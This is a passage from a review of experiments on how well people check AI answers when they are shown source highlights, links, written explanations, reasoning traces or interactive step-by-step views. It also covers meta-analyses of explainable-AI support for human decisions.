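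The standard deviations are large, partly because each student saw only about five answers of each kind. If the groups were roughly equal in size, the drop on wrong answers is about 2.6 times its standard error, so it is unlikely to be due to chance. The gain on right answers is only 0.9 times its standard error, so it could easily be due to chance.

The scoring rule makes the gain even more doubtful. When a student ran out of time, the researchers recorded the verdict as "incorrect", which counted as a success if the answer was wrong and a failure if it was right. Students without highlights were slower, so they probably ran out of time more often. Suppose 7% of their checks timed out and none did in the other group. Among the checks they finished, students without highlights would then have recognised about 85% of the right answers, the same share as students with highlights. They would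 still have caught about 70% of the wrong answers, compared with 55% for students with highlights. The rule could therefore explain the whole benefit of highlights but only a small part of the harm.

Some of the wrong answers that students accepted suggest why the colours misled them. In a passage about an American football game, a kicker scored two field goals in the fourth quarter and then a third that ended the game. The model tagged the first two but not the third, and answered "two". In another problem, it tagged the right facts about the cost of a music festival but did not subtract a youth club's contribution. In a third problem, it multiplied 17 by 241 and got 4,100 instead of 4,097. In the last two cases, the matching colours accurately showed that the model had copied the facts from the question, but it made its mistake after that step.

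### How often the model has to be right

Real reviewers usually see far fewer errors than these students did. If m is the share of answers that are right, the expected accuracy of the reviewers is

with highlights: 0.8448m + 0.5483(1 − m)

without highlights: 0.7882m + 0.7221(1 − m)

The gain and the loss are equal when 0.0566m = 0.1738(1 − m), which gives m = 0.754. Highlights therefore raise total accuracy only if the model is right more than about 75% of the time.

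Nguyen and colleagues used the same formula to estimate how well people would do on 17 sets of questions, and found an average gain of 3.3 points. Part of that gain came from the models answering more accurately when they wrote tags. On SpartQA, a set of questions about spatial relations, the five models were right only 47% to 72% of the time, and the estimates fell for all of them.

The next table applies the students' rates to 1,000 answers. The last column shows how many times worse missing an error must be than rejecting a correct answer before highlights do more harm than good.

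| Wrong answers in 1,000 | Errors missed, without → with highlights | Right answers rejected, without → with highlights | Cost ratio at which highlights stop helping |
|---|---|---|---|
| 250 | 69 → 113 | 159 → 116 | 1 |
| 50 | 14 → 23 | 201 → 147 | 6.2 |
| 10 | 3 → 5 | 210 → 154 | 32 |

With 50 wrong answers, people who see highlights miss about nine more errors but mistakenly reject about 54 fewer correct answers. Which matters more depends on the consequences of each mistake. If a rejected answer only gets a second look, a mistaken rejection takes a few minutes to resolve. A missed error in a medical dose or a contract can do far more than six times as much harm. As models err less often, highlights add fewer missed errors, while the number of mistaken rejections they prevent hardly changes, so the argument for highlights gets stronger as long as the harm from each missed error stays the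 same.

But if all mistakes count equally, accepting every answer unread is better than checking. If 50 of the 1,000 answers are wrong, accepting them all produces 50 mistakes, while checking produces 170 with highlights and 215 without. Checking with highlights is the best of the three choices only if missing an error is between 5.4 and 6.2 times as bad as rejecting a right answer. Below that range, accepting everything is better, and above it, checking plain text is better. This comparison leaves out the reviewers' time. Highlights would save about four hours per 1,000 answers, which a team could spend on second checks.

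These calculations assume that people's rates stay the same when errors are rare. The students saw errors in half of their cases, so they had good reason to stay alert. Someone who sees an error in only one case out of 20 would probably accept answers more readily, with or without colours.

### Sentences picked out by a second model

Other researchers have used highlights to shorten the search through long sources. *Attribute First, then Generate* (Slobodkin, Hirsch and colleagues, 2024) describes a system that chooses its citations before writing, the reverse of the usual order. It selects short spans from the source documents, groups them, and writes one sentence from each group. The selected spans serve as the citations. In long answers to questions, these citations were about 45 times shorter than citations to whole documents.

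Annotators then judged whether the cited text fully supported each sentence. With the short spans, this took 22 seconds instead of 47 for summaries, and 35 instead of 59 for long answers. The spans fully supported 94.4% of the sentences in long answers, compared with 87.6% for whole documents. For summaries, support fell from 89.3% to 79.9%, although the missing detail was often in a neighbouring sentence. The study measured how long people took to check support, but not whether they caught more wrong answers.

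Radevski, Gashteovski and colleagues (2025), in *On Synthesizing Data for Context Attribution in Question Answering*, cite this work as evidence that whole sentences are the best size for highlights. But the timed comparison was between short spans and whole documents, so it can't show that sentences are better than phrases or paragraphs. Hirsch, Slobodkin and colleagues (2025), in *LAQuer*, argue that even sentence-level citations can be too broad, because one sentence of an answer may contain several facts from different sources. Their system, which they did not test with users, lets the reader select a few words of the answer and looks for the source of only the fact they state.

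Radevski and colleagues trained a small model, with one billion parameters, to find the sentences that support a finished answer. To create its training data, they gave a larger model selected sentences from Wikipedia and had it write questions and answers based on them, so they already knew which sentences supported each answer.

Twelve people used its highlights to judge whether answers were correct according to a given text. They also judged answers with no highlights, and answers with poor highlights from an untrained version of the same small model. The researchers varied the order of the three conditions so that practice would not favour any one of them.

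| Highlights | Time per answer | Correct judgements |
|---|---|---|
| None | 171.8 s | 84.1% |
| From the untrained model | 163.4 s | 77.3% |
| From the trained model | 148.6 s | 86.4% |

Good highlights saved 23 seconds per answer. The 2.3-point gain in accuracy is too small to mean much. The three percentages are consistent with 132 judgements per condition, or 11 per person, which would make the gain three judgements. Poor highlights lowered accuracy by about seven points, and a reader who doesn't already know the text is unlikely to notice that the highlights are poor.

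This study also doesn't report results separately for right and wrong answers, so its better result may not contradict the study of students. If 85% of the answers were right, the students' rates would imply a gain of about 2.2 points from highlights, nearly the same as here, even though highlights made the students miss many more errors.

### Links, source labels and visible calculations

Kim, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues (2025) provide the clearest evidence that sources can help people reject wrong answers, in *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models*. They gave 308 people eight yes-or-no or either-or questions each, such as whether more than two thirds of South America's population lives in Brazil, along with answers from a fictional chatbot. Half of the answers were wrong. Some came with three links to real web pages, which mostly contained accurate information.

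For answers without a written explanation, links raised people's accuracy from 67.2% to 73.4% when the chatbot was right and from 21.8% to 31.8% when it was wrong. Unlike the students' highlights, links improved accuracy in both cases. People still accepted 68% of the wrong answers that came with links. The researchers had chosen questions that most people get wrong on their own, which made errors unusually hard to catch.

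Of the 308 participants, 189 never opened a link. When the chatbot was wrong, people who opened at least one link were right 37.0% of the time, compared with 24.2% for those who had links but opened none. The people who opened links may have been more careful to begin with, so the links may not explain the whole difference. Links also made people more confident when the chatbot was wrong, from 4.92 to 5.43 on a seven-point scale, even though most people were mistaken in those cases.

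People describe their own checking habits more favourably. *When Should I Trust This?* (Warren, Eser and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 1,000 American chatbot users, and only 39 said they never verified answers. Reviewing the chatbot's sources was among the most common methods respondents reported.

Warren and colleagues also showed each of 5,151 American adults a screenshot of one chatbot answer, which was right or wrong. The wrong answers included advice to water a snake plant every day and a starting dose five times too high for a blood-pressure drug. Some screenshots had a label giving the chatbot's confidence or small source icons, which showed that a source existed but not whether it supported the answer. The type of label explained only about 0.2% of the variation in how accurate people thought the answer was. People rated right answers 3.78 out of 5 and wrong ones 3.63, so they could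 barely tell the two apart.

*Linking Event-sequence Data Claims to Analytic Provenance in Chatbots* (Law, Li and colleagues, 2026) found much larger effects from showing the evidence itself. Ninety people whose work involved data analysis rated claims about visits to a shopping website, from −3 (very inaccurate) to +3 (very accurate). Four of the ten claims were wrong. One of these used a figure for all ages to describe visitors aged 45 to 70.

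| What people saw | Average rating of right claims | Average rating of wrong claims |
|---|---|---|
| The claim alone | 1.11 | 1.63 |
| The program code and its output | 2.40 | 0.03 |
| The steps of the analysis, with errors marked in red | 2.79 | −2.17 |

The impressive result in the last row shows only that people believe a fact-checker that is never wrong, since the system had found every error and marked it in red. The middle row is more encouraging because people became more doubtful of the wrong claims even though nobody had marked the errors in the code, and about half of this group had little or no programming experience. In an earlier experiment by the same team, all the claims were right, and showing the analysis again raised the ratings. Because there were no wrong claims, the higher ratings could reflect either better judgement or greater trust. Law and colleagues acknowledge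 that neither experiment tested whether people made better decisions.

### Why the results differ

The most likely reason is that the highlights gave people different amounts of new evidence. The students could already see the whole question, which was short. The colours linked the model's reasoning to facts in the question and made that reasoning look carefully grounded. But a web page or a highlighted sentence in a long document can contradict the answer, as the contract clause did in the earlier example. Highlights that accurately show what the model relied on may therefore be less useful for catching errors than a link to a reliable source.

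Highlighting a source sentence is useful when an answer misquotes a date or name, but much less useful when the model has the facts right and adds them up wrongly, as in several of the students' problems. To catch those errors, readers have to redo the calculation, and the highlighting may lead them to think this is unnecessary.

The time limit probably made this worse. The students had two minutes to read a problem and follow several steps of reasoning without taking notes, which made it tempting to match colours instead of checking the answer. In the study with 12 people, checks took more than two minutes on average in every condition, so participants had time to read beyond the highlights. No experiment has varied the time limit while keeping the highlights the same, so its effect remains a guess.

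The highlights also differed in quality. A model that has overlooked a fact will probably also fail to tag it, as with the third field goal, so its tags are likely to be worst when its answer is wrong. A second model that searches the source independently could still find the missing sentence. But the one trained on Wikipedia learned only from answers that the text supported. Given a wrong answer, it might highlight the sentence that contradicts the answer, which a person looking for errors needs to see, or one that merely shares some of the answer's words, which could mislead them. The published accuracy tests don't distinguish these cases.

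## People checking answers with written explanations

Language models usually produce explanations in prose, which give reasons to believe an answer, whereas a highlight only points to part of a source. People shown written explanations generally accept more answers. Where researchers counted right and wrong answers separately, acceptance of right answers usually rose more than acceptance of wrong ones. People became clearly better at correcting mistakes in only one of these experiments. It used law-school questions, and the explanations also covered the options the model had not chosen.

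### Five ways to present an exam answer

Palod, Biswas and Kambhampati (2026), in *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations*, gave high-school graduates problems in mathematics, physics and chemistry from an Indian engineering entrance exam. Few participants could solve them, so most had to judge the answers of a model, DeepSeek R1, largely by what came with them. Each person judged eight answers, four of them wrong, and earned 25 cents for every correct judgement. The researchers assigned 25 people to each of five versions:

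- the answer alone
- the answer with its reasoning trace, which is the text R1 generates before answering
- the answer with a summary of that trace
- the answer with a one-sided explanation of why it was right
- the answer with a two-sided explanation, giving reasons why it might be right and reasons why it might be wrong

| What people saw | Right answers accepted | Wrong answers accepted | Difference (points) | False trust |
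|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answer alone | 60.4% | 54.2% | 6.2 | 47.3% |
| Reasoning trace | 75.0% | 54.0% | 21.0 | 41.9% |
| Summary | 66.0% | 51.0% | 15.0 | 43.6% |
| One-sided explanation | 74.0% | 58.0% | 16.0 | 43.9% |
| Two-sided explanation | 67.7% | 46.9% | 20.8 | 40.9% |

The difference measures how well people told right answers from wrong ones, since someone who accepted answers at random would score about zero. False trust is the share of accepted answers that were wrong.

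In Palod and colleagues' study, people who saw traces accepted 15 percentage points more of the right answers than people who saw the answer alone, and no more of the wrong ones. Their overall accuracy was 60.4%, the same as with two-sided explanations. People who saw summaries also judged both right and wrong answers better than those who saw the answer alone. These figures don't support the paper's conclusion that traces and one-sided explanations are persuasive but not informative, and that only two-sided explanations help people tell right from wrong.

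False trust was highest when people saw only the answer, which the researchers attribute to participants' limited knowledge. Yet the paper also states that traces and one-sided explanations significantly increased false trust, and its main text reports no significance tests. False trust is also a misleading measure of how well people catch errors, because it falls when they accept more right answers. People with one-sided explanations accepted more wrong answers than people who saw only the answer, but their false trust was lower.

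The sample is too small to settle much. Each row includes about 100 judgements of wrong answers, so the gap between two-sided explanations and the answer alone is about seven judgements, or roughly one standard error. Another table in the paper implies that people accepted 55% of wrong answers with traces and 53% with the answer alone, which reverses the tiny gap shown here. The clearest effect is that traces and one-sided explanations led people to accept more right answers, by about two standard errors. That calculation treats each person's judgements as independent, so even this result is less certain than it looks.

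Traces and two-sided explanations tied on accuracy only because half of the answers were wrong. If 950 of 1,000 answers were right, and people still caught errors and rejected right answers at the same rates, they would catch about four more errors with two-sided explanations than with traces. They would also reject about 69 more right answers. Two-sided explanations would then be better only if missing an error were about 20 times as bad as rejecting a right answer.

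In an experiment with 290 people, Benk and Miller (2026, *Same Performance, Hidden Bias*) compared a system that recommends an answer with one designed to help people test their own hypotheses. Both groups performed equally well, but people given recommendations decided on less evidence and made a different mix of errors. Experts were as susceptible to this as novices.

### What the explanations contained

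An example from Palod and colleagues shows why two-sided explanations can make people doubt right answers. The explanations had to include 250 words against every answer, even the correct ones. When R1 correctly evaluated an integral, the reasons against its answer were slips that somebody might make, such as a sign error that would lead to option B, but R1 had made none of them.

Participants also said whether each explanation had helped them understand how the AI reached its answer. They said yes for 83.0% of the one-sided explanations but only 56.5% of the reasoning traces. A different model, DeepSeek V3, had written the one-sided explanations after seeing R1's answers, with no record of how R1 had reached them. The traces came from the runs that produced the answers, so they were more likely to be faithful, but participants clearly preferred the plausible explanations.

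When people found a trace helpful, they accepted 86.7% of answers and judged 55.8% correctly. When they found it unhelpful, they accepted only 35.6% but judged 66.7% correctly. Palod and colleagues take this as a sign that convincing explanations make people worse at detecting errors. But participants rated each trace after judging the answer, so some may have called a trace unhelpful because they had already rejected its conclusion.

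The best format may also depend on what the reader knows. People who thought they could solve a problem with more time were right 64.0% of the time with two-sided explanations, 61.7% with traces and 47.4% with the answer alone. People who couldn't solve it were right 58.9% of the time with traces, 56.7% with two-sided explanations and 46.7% with the answer alone. People who already knew how to solve it did best with the answer alone (80.0%). The sample was small and each group had few judgements, so these differences are only suggestions for further research.

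### Explanations next to links

*Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models* also tested written explanations of the fictional chatbot's answers in the experiment on links described earlier. Half of the answers were wrong. The researchers generated the explanations by asking ChatGPT why each answer was correct, even when it was wrong, so all the explanations were one-sided.

| What came with the answer | Right answers accepted | Wrong answers accepted | Overall accuracy |
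|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 67.2% | 78.2% | 44.5% |
| Explanation | 78.2% | 82.8% | 47.7% |
| Links | 73.4% | 68.2% | 52.6% |
| Explanation and links | 79.9% | 76.9% | 51.5% |

Without any support, people accepted wrong answers more often than right ones because the researchers had chosen questions that most people get wrong. An explanation raised acceptance of right answers by 11.0 points and of wrong answers by 4.6 points. The 4.6-point increase is only about 1.4 times its standard error, but it is close to the 3.8 points that Palod and colleagues found for one-sided explanations, which makes a small harmful effect more likely.

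Highlights had a larger effect in the study of students, where acceptance of wrong answers rose from 28% to 45%. This doesn't show that written explanations are safer than highlights, because the students without highlights already had the model's written reasoning, and the study measured the effect of adding highlights to it. Those students also accepted wrong answers at a much lower rate to begin with, which left more room for an increase.

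Adding an explanation to the links undid most of their benefit for wrong answers, which people then accepted 76.9% of the time, up from 68.2% with links alone. This may be partly because people felt less need to check. When the chatbot was wrong, they opened a link 27.9% of the time without an explanation and 22.1% with one. When wrong answers had no links, an explanation cut the share of people who wanted to ask a follow-up question from 65.3% to 27.6%.

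Participants thought the explanations justified wrong answers about as well as right ones, rating them 5.51 and 5.52 on a seven-point scale. Explanations also raised people's confidence in their final answers from 4.92 to 5.47 when the chatbot was wrong, which is when those answers were most often mistaken.

People accepted fewer wrong answers when the chatbot's explanation contradicted itself than when the explanation was consistent or missing. For example, it answered that more than two thirds of South America's population lives in Brazil, then gave Brazil's population as about 213 million and the continent's as about 430 million, which makes Brazil's share roughly half. It also answered that skin contains more water than the lungs, then gave 64% for skin and 83% for lungs.

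Only three of the 12 explanations for wrong answers contained a contradiction, and the researchers had not planted them, so something else about those three questions could explain part of the effect. The finding still makes sense, because a reader can spot a contradiction without knowing the subject. Readers would lose this warning if a model wrote more consistent explanations for its wrong answers.

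### Predictions and proposals

An explanation gives people less to check when the available information does not determine the right answer. In *Human Decision-Making with Persuasive and Narrative LLM Explanations*, Marusich, Dhooghe and colleagues (2026) asked 320 people to judge either whether somebody's income was above a threshold or whether a student would pass a course. All participants saw a table of facts and a prediction from GPT-4o. Three of the four groups also saw a written explanation in neutral, somewhat persuasive or extremely persuasive language, depending on the group. Each person judged 20 cases and learned after each one whether they had been right.

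The researchers expected more persuasive explanations to lower accuracy, but accuracy did not differ significantly among the four groups. People followed the predictions more often when they saw explanations, whether the predictions were right or wrong. An exploratory analysis suggested that the more persuasive versions might slow people down and make them worse at telling right predictions from wrong ones. However, the most persuasive explanations contained exaggerated and manipulative language, so this result may not apply to ordinary persuasive writing.

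Participants could already see the facts the model used to write its explanations. A student's study time and parents' education don't determine whether the student passes, so even a careful reader could rarely show that a prediction was wrong. In terms of the override rule, the explanations gave people no new independent evidence, although they may have drawn attention to facts people would have missed.

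*Narrative AI and the Human-AI Oversight Paradox in Evaluating Early-Stage Innovations* (Lane, Boussioux and colleagues, 2025) describes a field experiment in which 228 evaluators screened 48 early-stage innovation proposals. Some worked without AI, some saw an AI's recommendations, and others saw the recommendations with written reasons. Across 3,002 decisions, evaluators with AI were 19% more likely to agree with its recommendations than those without, especially when it recommended rejection. Adding written reasons increased agreement further but did not improve decisions compared with recommendations alone. Agreement depended on how persuasive the reasons were and how consistent they were across the judging criteria.

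*AI explanations may do more harm than good* (Wright, 2026) describes a newer version of the research, which measured "productive overrides", cases in which a person recognises a flawed recommendation and rejects it. The written reasons made such overrides rarer, although defenders of explanations hope for more of them. Lane and colleagues argue that evaluators relied on persuasive text instead of checking for themselves. As a result, evaluators rejected more proposals that an independent expert panel would have advanced.

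The 2025 version reports that both groups with AI outperformed people working alone, but the newer version reports that only recommendations without reasons improved decisions. The correct answers are also less certain than those to an exam problem, because the expert panel could have been wrong about which proposals were promising.

### Law-school questions and visual puzzles

The best evidence in favour of written explanations comes from Cohen, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making*. They divided 80 university students into four groups of 20 and gave them ten logical reasoning questions from the LSAT, the American law-school admission test, together with ChatGPT-5's answers. Six of the answers were right and four were wrong.

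| What came with the model's answer | Followed it when right | Corrected it when wrong | Overall accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 62.5% | 27.5% | 48.5% |
| Explanation by the model | 89.2% | 47.5% | 72.5% |
| Explanation by an expert | 68.3% | 36.2% | 55.5% |
| The model's probability for each option | 55.0% | 35.0% | 47.0% |

To correct the model, a student had to reject its answer and then choose the right one from the remaining options. This is harder than the task in Palod and colleagues' study, which only required rejecting a wrong answer. Only the students who saw the model's explanations were more accurate than the model itself (72.5% against 60%).

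The correction rates correspond to 38 and 22 of 80 wrong answers, a difference of about 2.7 standard errors if the judgements are independent. The paper's own test of this result is harder to trust because it reports identical statistics for the correction rate and overall accuracy, probably because of a copying mistake. Even with the best support, students corrected fewer than half of the model's errors.

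The same paper reports a less favourable result on RAVEN puzzles, in which people work out the missing picture in a grid. In this study, 100 students worked alone or with one of four kinds of AI support, 20 to a group. Accuracy was 24.6% for those working alone and between 53.5% and 60.5% for the groups with AI. Students given written explanations, predicted probabilities or heatmaps were not significantly more accurate than those given only the AI's answer. The heatmaps are a form of input attribution because they came from an ablation method, which covered small squares of each image and measured how much the model's score changed.

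Students who saw written explanations corrected 16.2% of the AI's errors, compared with 37.5% for students who saw probabilities. According to SmarterArticles' *When AI Should Not Explain Itself* (2026), the researchers first titled their paper "The Persuasion Paradox" and warned that fluent explanations systematically increase confidence and reliance. In August 2026 they gave it a more cautious title and reported that the differences in correction rates were not statistically significant.

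Another reason to be careful with this comparison is that the two groups saw mistakes by different models, and some mistakes may have been easier to correct. The written explanations accompanied answers from Claude 3.7 Sonnet, while the probabilities came from DCNet, a network trained on RAVEN puzzles. Cohen and colleagues chose ten puzzles separately for each group to get six right answers and four wrong ones.

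### Why explanations helped on one task

Cohen and colleagues suggest that written explanations suit the LSAT because the questions are also verbal, whereas people have to translate a description of a visual puzzle back into shapes and positions. The explanations probably differed in quality too. Claude could not reliably count the shapes in some puzzles, so the researchers added the counts to its prompt.

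The prompts may be another reason. For the LSAT questions, the researchers asked ChatGPT-5 to comment briefly on every answer choice, so students could read about the right option even when the model had chosen a different one, and might be persuaded by that comment. For the puzzles, they asked Claude only for the reasoning behind its best choice. The LSAT explanations were closer to Palod and colleagues' two-sided format, but had the advantage of discussing specific alternatives, not just ways the answer might be wrong. No experiment has varied this feature while keeping the task and model the same, so its effect is unknown.

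The probabilities may have looked more useful for the puzzles than for the LSAT questions because DCNet often spread its probability over several options, which could alert people to a close decision. ChatGPT-5 often gave a very high probability for a wrong LSAT answer. It also generated those figures when asked, rather than having them calculated from its outputs. The researchers had not calibrated either set of probabilities.

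Cohen and colleagues also calculated how accurate the answers would have been if they had used DCNet's answer whenever its first choice led its second by more than 10 percentage points, and the student's answer otherwise. Accuracy rose from 60.5% to 69.5%. The gain came entirely from following more of DCNet's right answers (95.0% instead of 75.8%), because students could no longer override it when it was confident. The share of its errors that were corrected fell from 37.5% to 31.2%. The calculation is only an illustration, since it reuses the answers of 20 students who had already seen DCNet's choices, but it shows that leaving only the close decisions to people can raise accuracy without any explanation.

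### Confidence without accuracy

In a third experiment by Cohen and colleagues, twenty-seven students answered RAVEN puzzles alone, then saw the AI's answer, and then saw either a written explanation or a heatmap. They could change their answer after each new piece of help.

| Stage | Accuracy | Average confidence (1 to 5) |
|---|---|---|
| Before the AI's answer | 37.0% | 3.66 |
| After the AI's answer | 49.8% | 3.61 |
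| After the explanation or heatmap | 48.8% | 3.81 |

The AI's answer improved students' accuracy but not their confidence, while the explanation or heatmap raised only their confidence. When a student's first answer differed from a wrong AI answer, 33.67% of the students' answers were right both before and after the explanation. So explanations did not help students recover from errors, although the sample was too small to rule out a modest effect.

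In the LSAT experiment, however, students rated the model's explanations highest for clarity, understanding and trust, and these explanations also produced the best results. High ratings can therefore accompany a real benefit, but an evaluator could not tell from the ratings alone whether there was one.

Explanations might also help people learn how a model behaves, even if they don't help people judge a particular answer. Hong and Roth (2026), in *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?*, showed people a yes-or-no question, GPT-4's answer, and a slightly different follow-up question. For example, if the first question was whether a cheetah could outrun a car, the second might be whether it could outrun a sports car. Participants predicted the model's answer to the follow-up before seeing its explanation of the original answer, and then again after seeing it.

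The explanations helped both people and language-model judges make better predictions. Accuracy rose by about 30 percentage points on average for a weaker judge and about 15 for a stronger one, partly because the stronger judge already predicted better without explanations. Explanations written after the answer helped slightly more than step-by-step reasoning. These results agree with Mayne and colleagues' earlier finding that a model's explanation of one decision often helps others predict its next one.

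People who can predict a model's answer can't necessarily tell whether it is wrong. A loan officer might predict that a model will reject the next applicant with an employment gap, but to catch a mistaken rejection, the officer also needs to know whether gaps matter for repayment.

### Reasoning shown one step at a time

People may find errors more easily if an interface helps them inspect the reasoning. Zhou, Nguyen and colleagues (2026), in *Improving Human Verification of LLM Reasoning through Interactive Explanation Interfaces*, tested this by having 125 people check solutions to school mathematics problems. One problem asked for the area of a bathroom 10 six-inch tiles wide and 20 long. Each participant saw ten solutions in one of four formats, decided whether each was correct, and identified the first faulty step if it was not.

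The plain format showed the reasoning as ordinary text. The three interactive formats placed the problem and a summary of its key numbers beside the reasoning, gave each quantity its own colour, and let people move through the steps with buttons.

| Format | Error detection rate | Average time per solution |
|---|---|---|
| Plain text | 73.5% | 64.7 s |
| Interactive text, one step at a time | 80.6% | 60 s |
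| Interactive code-like steps | 82.5% | 60 s |
| Interactive diagram of the steps | 85.6% | 57.9 s |

The interactive formats improved both speed and error detection, whereas the students who saw highlights were faster but missed more errors. One likely reason is that Zhou and colleagues required people to locate the faulty step, which makes it harder to accept a solution just because its colours match. Moving through the steps one by one may also encourage people to check each calculation, and a diagram makes it easier to see where a number came from. Because the formats changed several things at once, the experiment can't show how much the colours contributed.

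The two studies also used different errors. Zhou and colleagues used solutions with nine kinds of planted mistakes, such as a wrong unit conversion, a miscalculation or a missing step. The students in the highlighting study saw errors that a model had made itself, including overlooked facts. A clear layout is likely to help more with a wrong calculation on the screen than with a misreading that runs through the whole solution.

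The solutions came from a pool of 450 wrong ones and 50 right ones, so errors were far more common than in ordinary use. People who expect to find errors will probably check more carefully, and they may also reject more correct solutions. No group saw the answer without the reasoning. The experiment therefore supports interactive formats over plain text when people have been told to look for mistakes, but it doesn't show whether busy users would use the buttons.

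## What many studies say when pooled

Adding an explanation to an AI's prediction makes people about one percentage point more accurate on average. Haag (2026) found this in *How explanations from XAI-based decision support affect human task performance*, a meta-analysis, which statistically combines the results of many studies. (XAI means explainable AI.) The effect varies widely between tasks, and two theories about how people check answers explain some of the variation.

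### Which experiments count

Haag found 27 papers, containing 33 studies, that met these conditions:

- The explanations were feature scores, similar examples or counterfactuals.
- The researchers ran an experiment with people and measured how well they did a task.
- A control group had either no AI or an AI without explanations.
- Each person saw only one kind of support.
- Every decision was objectively right or wrong.
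- The paper or its authors supplied enough data to calculate how much people's scores varied.
- People saw the explanations during the task, not only afterwards.
- People decided the cases themselves instead of guessing what the model would say.

These rules make the studies comparable, but they exclude much of the evidence in the preceding sections. They exclude the fraud studies because the same three analysts worked under every condition. They also exclude studies of written explanations of chatbot answers, which are not one of the three eligible kinds of explanation.

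Because the tasks differ in difficulty, a meta-analysis expresses each result as a standardised mean difference:

effect = (average accuracy with explanations − average accuracy in the control group) / standard deviation of people's accuracy

In these experiments, people's accuracy often has a standard deviation of around 10 percentage points. An effect of 0.5 standard deviations would then be a gain of about five points.

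### What the prediction does alone

Haag made two comparisons:

| People with explained AI, compared with | Participants | Effect | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| People with no AI | 4,589 | 0.52 | 0.28 to 0.76 |
| People with AI but no explanations | 7,706 | 0.09 | 0.01 to 0.16 |

The first comparison can credit explanations with a benefit that comes from the prediction. Schemmer, Hemmer and colleagues (2022), in *A Meta-Analysis of the Utility of Explainable Artificial Intelligence*, list the accuracy of all three groups in several experiments, including these:

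| Task | People alone | With a prediction | With a prediction and explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Judging the fat content of meals | 46.5% | 68.0% | 74.0% |
| Predicting income | 64.0% | 70.0% | 73.0% |
| Predicting reoffending | 63.7% | 63.9% | 60.0% |

In the meal task, people who saw AI predictions with explanations scored 27.5 points higher than people working alone, but the predictions accounted for 21.5 of those points and the explanations for only 6. In the reoffending task, people who saw explanations did worst of all. Only a comparison with people who saw predictions without explanations isolates the effect of the explanations.

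An effect of 0.09 is very small. If scores follow a bell curve, a randomly chosen person with explanations would be more accurate than a randomly chosen person without them about 52.5% of the time. Five of the 68 estimates behind the 0.09 average account for most of the disagreement between studies. Without them, the effect is 0.10.

In the second comparison, some control groups saw the model's confidence as well as its prediction, so the average can't show whether explanations are better than a confidence score. The comparison also covers only total accuracy, which doesn't show whether people caught more wrong recommendations.

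### Weaker studies and larger effects

Haag rated each study's risk of bias with a checklist from medical research. It asks, for example, whether researchers assigned people to groups at random and whether they dropped participants afterwards. For the comparison with unexplained AI, the riskier studies reported larger benefits:

| Risk of bias | Effect of adding explanations | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
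| Low | 0.05 | −0.04 to 0.14 |
| Some concerns | 0.11 | −0.04 to 0.25 |
| High | 0.28 | 0.11 to 0.45 |

The paper calls the middle result statistically significant, although its interval includes zero. Leaving out the high-risk studies lowers the overall effect to 0.07, with an interval from −0.01 to 0.15, so even the small average benefit may not be real. The benefit over having no AI remains without the high-risk studies. It was 0.62 in the low-risk studies and 0.37 in those with some concerns.

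The kind of explanation made no significant difference. Feature scores, the kind closest to input attribution, had an effect of 0.11 (0.02 to 0.19) and were the only kind with a significant benefit of their own. But the order of the three kinds has changed since an earlier version of the analysis, Haag (2024), in *The Effect of Explainable AI-based Decision Support on Human Task Performance*:

| Kind of explanation | Effect in 2024 (14 papers) | Effect in 2026 (27 papers) |
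|---|---|---|
| Feature scores | 0.06 | 0.11 |
| Similar examples | 0.18 | 0.07 |
| Counterfactuals | 0.17 | −0.02 |

Feature scores ranked last when fewer studies were pooled and first when more were added, so neither ranking is a good reason to choose one kind over another.

In 2022, Schemmer and colleagues found no significant benefit from explanations. Their estimate was 0.07, nearly the same as Haag's, but they had far fewer participants, so the interval was wide, from −0.15 to 0.30. The two analyses agree, but this is weak confirmation because eight of the nine papers that Schemmer and colleagues pooled are also in Haag's analysis. Schemmer and colleagues also estimated that the true effect in a new experiment would probably lie between −0.59 and 0.74. Explanations could therefore help a lot on one task and do real harm on another, even though the average is near zero.

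### When people and AI together beat both

A bank could also let the model or the officer decide alone. In *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?*, Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024) therefore compared people using AI with whichever did better alone, the people or the AI. They pooled 370 effects from 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023.

People with AI did better than people alone, by 0.64, but worse than the better of the two, by 0.23 (interval 0.07 to 0.39). The result depended heavily on which was better to begin with. Where people beat the AI, the combination beat both by 0.46. Where the AI beat people, the combination fell short of the AI by 0.54. One research team found both patterns with the same experimental design:

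| Task | AI alone | People alone | People with AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spotting fake hotel reviews | 73% | 55% | 69% |
| Identifying birds | 73% | 81% | 90% |

Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are good at a task are also good at judging when to trust the AI. This fits the argument for letting people override the model, which helps only if the reviewer knows something relevant. It is also a reason to be cautious about human review on tasks where the model is clearly better, since overrides on those tasks did harm on average.

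Neither explanations nor confidence scores made a significant difference to how well the combination did. This result comes from comparing different experiments, so it is weaker evidence than Haag's second comparison, in which each experiment had its own control group.

Very little of the pooled evidence concerns language models. None of the 27 papers Haag pooled involved people checking the output of a generative language model. Most of the studies that used text had a classifier label it, for instance as toxic or as a fake review. Vaccaro and colleagues' search ended about seven months after ChatGPT's release, and only 34 of their 370 effects came from tasks in which people created something, such as a text or an image. The averages describe people reviewing classifiers, so they may not carry over to someone checking a chatbot's answer against a document.

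### Explanations that let people check the answer

*In Search of Verifiability*, by Raymond Fok and Daniel Weld, argues that explanations improve decisions only to the extent that they let a person verify the recommendation. In its main example, an AI says whether a maze has a route from the entrance to the exit. Someone who sees only "yes" must either trust the answer or solve the maze. If the AI also draws its route, the person can check whether the line crosses a wall, which is quicker than finding a route themselves.

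Perfect checking would make even a poor AI useful. If the AI is right with probability a, and the person solves a share h of the remaining cases, the expected accuracy is

a + (1 − a) × h

In an example from Fok and Weld, the AI is right 10% of the time and the person 80% of the time. Together they reach 82% (0.1 + 0.9 × 0.8). The same formula gives 88% for an AI that is right 70% of the time and a person who solves 60% of the rest.

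Checking an AI's explanation can also confirm its answer without being able to rule it out. If the AI's route through a maze crosses a wall, the explanation is wrong, but another route may still reach the exit. If the question is which of three exits is nearest, a route to one of them does little to show that it is the nearest. Fok and Weld predict that people would need to see the shortest route to all three.

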